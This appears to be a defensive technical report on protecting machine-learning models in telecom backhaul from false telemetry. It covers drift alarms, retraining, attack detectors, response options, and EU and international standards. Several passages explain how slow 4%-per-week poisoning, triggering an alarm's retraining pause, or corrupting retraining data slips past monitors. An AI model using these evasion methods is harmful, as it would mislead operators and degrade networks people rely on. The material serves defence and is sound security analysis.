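Suppose an alarm sounds when a site's average traffic differs by more than 5% from the previous week. An attacker who raises the reported traffic by 4% a week never triggers it. After ten weeks, the reported traffic is

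1.04¹⁰ = 1.48

times its original level, an increase of 48%. The false data themselves have become the standard for comparison.

A fixed reference prevents this. Compared with the week before the attack, the second week's traffic is already 8% too high, and the alarm sounds. But real traffic also grows, and if it rises by 2% a month, the same alarm sounds in the third month and keeps sounding until someone updates the reference. If the software updates it automatically, the attacker can corrupt it again. It is safer to update the reference only after other evidence, such as the core's own traffic records, confirms the growth.

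Slow corruption can also affect routing. In the two-route example, an attacker who reports attenuation 4% lower each week reduces the storm's reading from 0.9 to about 0.51 after 14 weeks. The score then falls just below zero, and the controller leaves the traffic on a failing link. The earlier check that compares attenuation with rainfall would reject the storm's reading after ten weeks, when it falls below 0.6, however slowly the error grew. The check can expose the attack only when it rains, because in dry weather the reading is near zero and lowering it by 40% barely changes it.

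### Why an alarm does not identify an attack

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but new leaves, a new radio or a football match can all change them. Some attacks also cause almost no drift. If a link reports every ten seconds, an attacker who falsifies its readings for ten minutes during a storm changes 60 of roughly 259,000 readings in a month, which no comparison of monthly distributions would detect.

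An engineer needs different evidence to find the cause of an alarm. Maintenance records may explain a sudden change at one site. The comparisons used in data validation can confirm a storm or expose a false count, but a software bug could also produce a false count. An attack is more likely if the change follows an unexplained login, or if the false readings come from just the routers that share a known security flaw.

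CellScope suggests updating the model and comparing it with the old one. This may show which readings the model now treats differently, but a poisoned model would also differ from the old one, so the comparison can't show whether the new data are genuine.

### Retraining after an alarm

Retraining is the usual response to drift, and doing it only when the data change can save work. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the Dutch bank ING, on 16 series of processor and memory use from eight servers over about nine months. The bank had been retraining its models, which forecast demand two weeks ahead, every month. Retraining after a drift alarm instead reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecasts became more accurate for seven series and less accurate for eight, mostly by only a few per cent, but the error for one series grew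 by 19.2%.

That series came from a server with short, sudden changes. After each alarm, the detector has to collect new reference data before it can work again, and it missed a change during this pause. An attacker could set off an alarm with a harmless change and then attack during the pause. Monthly retraining has no such pause, but it takes in any false data that have accumulated. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest retraining on a schedule for series that change often and in response to alarms for the rest.

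Fully automatic retraining is more dangerous. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) presents a forecaster that normally adjusts its parameters gently but switches at once to an "aggressive update" if its recent errors differ too much from their usual distribution. This makes sense when demand has really changed, but if false data triggered the alarm, the model learns faster from that data.

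Suppose a forecast of 100 units moves 10% of the way towards the reported value in each gentle update and 50% in each aggressive one. With false reports of 150, three gentle updates raise the forecast to about 114, while three aggressive ones raise it to about 144. The operator computes the error from the same false reports, so the measured error shrinks as the forecast gets worse, and on a dashboard this would look like a successful repair.

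### Correcting forecasts without retraining

An operator can also leave the model alone and correct its output. Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, used a standard method from control engineering:

correction = K_p × latest error + K_i × sum of past errors + K_d × latest change in error.

The K_p term responds to the present error, the K_i term removes persistent error, and the K_d term responds to changes in the error. Sengendo and colleagues chose the three constants separately for each cell. They then added artificial changes to the Milan traffic data, such as a busy area that slowly expands, and averaged the results over 16 cells. For one forecasting model, the correction reduced the mean absolute error by 17% to 30%, depending on the type of change. For a simpler version of the model, the reduction was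 6% to 13%.

The correction moves the forecast towards the measured traffic even when the counts are false. Suppose the true traffic and the forecast are both 100, but a compromised router reports 120. If the correction closes a quarter of the remaining gap every ten minutes, the forecast reaches about 119 after 100 minutes. This is easier to undo than retraining on false counts, because the model's parameters stay the same and the operator only has to reset the correction.

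### Detectors that forget

Updating a model can also make it worse at recognising attacks it has already learned. Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, studied this with the laboratory data on jamming and other attacks on optical signals. They fed a small neural network 200 batches of 100 samples containing one type of attack, then 200 batches with the next type, until it had seen all six types twice. A detector that never updated kept recognising the first attack but failed on the others. One that updated after every batch learned each new attack, but its accuracy dropped again when an old one returned.

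Their remedy is to store samples of past attacks and, when accuracy falls below 90%, swap them for some of the normal samples in the next batch, so that normal and attack samples each make up half. The detector then recovered an average of 13.5 batches sooner, which is 22.5 hours at one sample a minute from a single channel, as in the laboratory data. Combining the stored samples with an extra network layer shortened the time to regain 95% balanced accuracy by 37%, or by 57% when training left the original layer unchanged.

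The method assumes that the operator eventually labels the attacks the detector missed. If nobody notices an attack, its samples enter the next update as normal data, and the detector learns to accept them. The stored samples also need protection, since an attacker who can alter them can choose what the detector retains.

A cautious policy therefore does not let an alarm trigger retraining on its own. At ING, a data scientist has to check a new model before it goes into service, so Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues did not retrain immediately after each alarm. Mehrnia and colleagues recommend running a new model on a small part of the network first, known as canary deployment, and having a reliable way to return to the old one. For backhaul, the new model should also have to pass a test on past storms and failures from a protected dataset. This test would expose general damage to the model, but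 not necessarily a backdoor.

### Choosing a response

While engineers look for the cause of an alarm, the operator can limit the harm in several ways.

| Response | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the suspect data | Before false data reach the next model | The model learns nothing from that period |
| Restore an earlier model | After poisoned training | The operator loses everything the model has learned since |
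| Revert to fixed routing rules | When any output of the model may be wrong | Less traffic gets through in bad weather |
| Limit the size or rate of changes | Before anyone has noticed an attack | Slower reaction to real fades |
| Ask an engineer | When the readings alone cannot settle the matter | Minutes or hours of delay, and staff time |

Quarantine does little harm if it applies only to training data. Leaving out one week of an eight-week training set removes 12.5% of the data, and the operator can restore that week once someone has confirmed that it is genuine. But if the software quarantines every unusual week, the model will never be trained on severe storms. Quarantining live readings does more harm, because the controller has to choose routes every few seconds using only the remaining data.

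An operator that has kept dated copies of a model can restore an earlier one quickly, but it is hard to know how far back to go. In the example of slow corruption, a copy from the previous week would have been trained on nine weeks of false data. An older copy may be clean but lack training on new sites or recent types of attack. Restoring a model also does not protect against false live readings, which can cause errors in the old version too.

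Fixed rules avoid the model altogether. In the Gothenburg simulation, giving up the forecasts would have reduced admitted traffic by about 2% to 13% during the rain event, and very simple rules could reduce it further. A rule such as "switch to fibre when received power falls below −70 dBm" also depends on a reading that an attacker might falsify. Only a route that ignores telemetry is safe from falsified readings, but it can't respond to a storm.

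Limits on the size of changes can reduce the harm from a bad decision even when no alarm has sounded. Suppose a site sends 200 megabits per second over its microwave link, and the controller may move at most 40 megabits per second of that traffic to fibre every ten seconds. If a false reading starts a needless switch, a check that takes 20 seconds can stop it after 80 megabits per second have moved.

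The same limit causes losses in a real emergency. If a sudden fade cuts the link's capacity to 45 megabits per second, the traffic left on it exceeds capacity by 115, 75 and then 35 megabits per second over the next three ten-second steps, so about 2,250 megabits (280 megabytes) are lost or delayed. A correct forecast 50 seconds ahead would let the controller start early enough to avoid this.

An engineer can get evidence that the software doesn't have, for example by phoning a technician at the site. Waiting for this does little harm in fault diagnosis but is impractical for a controller that acts every ten seconds. With such a controller, the engineer decides whether to lift a limit, release quarantined data or restore a model. The operator must decide who may do this at night, a question that also comes up in management standards for deployed models.

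Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If every alarm switches the controller to fixed rules, an attacker who triggers an alarm just before a storm can make the network perform worse without fooling the model. A mild response to a single unexplained alarm, such as pausing retraining and tightening the limit on changes, gives the attacker less to gain. The operator can reserve fixed rules for cases where independent measurements also contradict the model's inputs.

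## What standards, guidance and law require

Operators largely decide for themselves which checks, training methods and alarms to use. A law can make some of these mandatory for every company it covers, with fines for those that don't comply. A technical standard is binding only when a law, contract or customer requires it, and advice from a public agency is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with attacks on models. Apart from separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, its security rules apply only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include most backhaul models.

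### Four documents on securing AI

The broadest standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It grew out of a public consultation on a British code of practice, according to Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop*. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its definition of an AI system includes anything engineered to produce forecasts, recommendations or decisions, so the standard covers both microwave fault classifiers and traffic forecasters.

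3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, sets out in TS 28.105 how to manage AI models in the radio access network, the core and network-management analytics. The specification has no section on backhaul, although an operator could apply the same process there. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025) reproduces version 19.3.0. A 2026 contribution by ruiyue, *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*, updated the machine-readable part to version 19.5.0.

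The other two documents are advice. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes its guidance as voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from three US agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review it in the announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

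| Document | Data validation | Robustness | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Companies shall check and sanitise data and inputs when designing a model, and again when revising it after user feedback or continuous learning | Systems shall withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Operators shall keep logs; they should analyse them and track performance |
| TS 28.105 | Handling of data errors; statistics on training data | Performance tests before deployment | Performance in use, triggers for updates, history of outputs |
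| NIST's taxonomy | Remove poisoned samples before training; record where data came from | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing or formal proofs, each at some cost | Ordinary accuracy measures usually reveal untargeted poisoning |
| Joint agency guidance | Verify and sign data on arrival; sanitise before every training | Adversarial testing, and formal verification where possible | Watch inputs and outputs; compare data distributions |

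In EN 304 223, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. To conform, an operator must keep logs, test a system before deploying it and have a tested recovery plan. On a strict reading, nobody has to search the logs for signs of drift or poisoning. The standard recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and being able to restore a known good state.

None of the four documents sets a perturbation budget, a maximum error or a false positive rate. EN 304 223 requires systems to withstand attacks but does not specify which ones, and operators may choose controls partly by cost and by their own tolerance for risk. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity. TS 28.105 provides for performance indicators in training and testing, but the party requesting the work may select them. Its sections on training and testing do not include a test against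 deliberate attacks.

3GPP has worked on building AI into its network architecture since Release 18, as *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) describes. Its security studies cover AI in the radio access network (TR 33.877), the core's support for AI (TR 33.784) and AI applications that use the network (TR 33.898). Such studies discuss threats and possible solutions, while 3GPP puts requirements in separate specifications. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* is also a report, not a set of requirements. Its use cases include anomaly detection and root-cause analysis, which are similar to diagnosing microwave failures.

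### Advice that could backfire on backhaul

NSA and its partners advise organisations to remove anomalous data points before training and not to store suspicious data. Applied to backhaul data, this advice could permanently erase the record of severe storms, so quarantining suspect data is safer.

The guidance also treats gradual change as a likely sign of drift and abrupt change as a likely sign of an attack. These are only likelihoods, and an engineer who relied on them would mistake an attacker who raises reported traffic by 4% a week for drift, and a new radio for an attack. The guidance bases the frequency of drift checks on the application and recommends continuous monitoring where the stakes are high.

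In 3GPP's summary of its framework, unsatisfactory validation results trigger retraining, which is risky if the telemetry is corrupted. Vassilev and colleagues describe this danger for models that detect attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so the detector later ignores a real attack. A backhaul fault detector that learns from live telemetry could have the same weakness.

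### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup plan.

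Systems that keep learning need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. These loops can form on backhaul without an attacker. When a controller moves a site's traffic from microwave to fibre, the byte counts on the microwave link fall, and a forecaster that retrains on those counts may wrongly learn that the site needs little capacity.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. Other articles cover data quality, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after a system enters service. Together, these articles serve the aims of all three defences, but the Act does not specifically require adversarial training or define an attack that a system must survive. Under Article 15, the European Commission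 is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. EN 304 223 does not appear to be harmonised. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue (EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025) lists no related directive or regulation.

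### When a backhaul model counts as high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. An explanatory recital refers to a list in another EU law for the meaning of "critical digital infrastructure", and that list includes providers of public electronic communications networks. A public operator's backhaul can therefore count as critical digital infrastructure, but a model used in it must also be a safety component to fall into this high-risk category.

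The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The recital is narrower, describing systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a model that only detects jamming or tampering on a fibre would probably not be high-risk.

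The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to the uses in Annex III, and so to any backhaul model that qualifies as high-risk under the critical-infrastructure category. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates. It could apply to a model built into a microwave radio, but only if the model is a safety component of the radio and the radio must be assessed by an outside body.

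### One model that advises and one that acts

A classifier that suggests the cause of a microwave failure to an engineer, who then chooses the remedy, is probably not a safety component under the EU AI Act. A wrong suggestion can prolong an outage, but the classifier doesn't protect equipment or people, and its failure alone would rarely endanger anyone. Even if it were a safety component, the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare a human assessment. The provider would have to document why the exemption applies.

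However, a system is not exempt just because it only gives advice. The recital mentions water-pressure monitoring, which may only warn someone, so a model that warned engineers about overheating batteries at a cell site could also count as a safety component.

The controller in the two-route example is harder to classify because it moves a site's traffic without approval. If it leaves traffic on a failing link, people nearby may be unable to make emergency calls. That supports a high-risk classification under the second part of the definition, which covers the consequences of failure. But the controller's purpose is to carry traffic efficiently, and choosing routes is part of how the network functions, which the recital distinguishes from a safety component. On balance, an ordinary rerouting model is probably not high-risk either. The argument for including it is much stronger if the manufacturer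 sells it specifically to keep emergency services connected.

Classification can also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Mehrnia and colleagues note that 3GPP and O-RAN designs separate analytics from control. A forecaster sold for capacity planning could therefore fall into a different class from a controller sold to protect emergency calls, even if the controller uses the forecaster's output.

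If the two-route controller did qualify, its provider would have to declare how accurately the controller chooses routes, protect it against false telemetry and plan for its failure, perhaps with a fixed routing rule. Nobody could approve every decision in time, so human oversight would mean being able to override or stop the controller. The operator would normally be a "deployer", with lighter duties. But ETSI points out that an operator can become a provider too by changing the system, so an operator that modifies a purchased controller may take on some of the manufacturer's obligations.

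### Duties that apply with or without AI

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law, covers operators of public networks whether or not the AI Act classifies their models as high-risk. It requires them to manage risks to their systems, including those from suppliers. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. These deadlines would apply, for example, if false telemetry caused a controller to cut off a large number of sites.

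The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires appropriate and proportionate measures against security compromises, which include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. A needless reroute that slows a site's traffic could count as a security compromise even if no data leaked and no equipment failed.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also places duties on suppliers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products such as routers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must also meet the Act's security requirements. These laws cover the intrusions and equipment flaws through which most false telemetry would enter, but none of them specifies how a learned model should handle false readings.

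### What operators can prove

TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports how several operators describe their practice in 2026. T-Mobile US says it is investing more in monitoring and reacting to AI. AT&T's technology chief warns that third-party software and AI agents create risks no single operator can solve. Telenor uses advanced AI models to test software for flaws and is reviewing its recovery plans. It also asks suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a patch exists, so it can take other precautions such as activating firewalls. These statements concern AI and network security in general and do not show which defences protect a particular backhaul model.

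In a survey by IBM and the industry association TM Forum, 72% of communication service providers considered their AI capabilities trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. TM Forum has an interest in this finding because it has launched a certification for trustworthy AI. Even so, the gap is consistent with the shortage of published tests on live networks.

Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on the subject, told TelecomTV that logs may not be enough, because an operator has to be able to reconstruct a decision. To reconstruct a needless switch to fibre, the operator would need to know the readings the controller received, the model's version, its training data and the limits on what it was allowed to change. The history of outputs and their context described in TS 28.105 could supply part of this record. For instance, it would show that the controller acted on an attenuation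 reading of 0.9, but not whether that reading was correct.

The winning team at a TM Forum event in Dallas demonstrated controls that stop automated operations and request human approval when the operations exceed set limits. The team chose the limits itself and used a simulated network.

### Should the requirements contain numbers?

General requirements have advantages. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk because it depends heavily on the application. For example, a wrong route does less harm at a site with a spare fibre than at one whose failure cuts off a valley. In the presentation *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, Teppo (2024), a security specialist at Ericsson, also says that AI-specific defences need further study and should suit the use case. Ericsson would have to meet any stricter rule, so it has an interest in the question, but the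 mixed results of adversarial training support Teppo's point.

A fixed test could also miss the methods attackers use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-website detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector could not classify confidently. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping and blurring images, instead of optimised changes. A company that had prepared only for a prescribed, optimised attack might have passed its test and still missed these samples.

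General wording allows two companies to make the same claim after very different tests. In the two-route example, a storm score of 0.20 withstands a change of 0.1 to every reading, but not a cut of 0.3 in the attenuation reading alone. A company that tested only the first attack could report that its model withstands adversarial attacks, and neither EN 304 223 nor Article 15 contains a provision that would rule out that attack as too weak.

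Telecom engineers are used to more exact definitions, such as the error threshold at which a microwave link from any manufacturer counts as unavailable. A universal perturbation budget would be harder to justify, because how much an attacker can change depends on the site and the checks that protect it. Without setting a budget, a standard could still require every test report to state which readings the tester changed, by how much, and how often the model then chose the wrong route.
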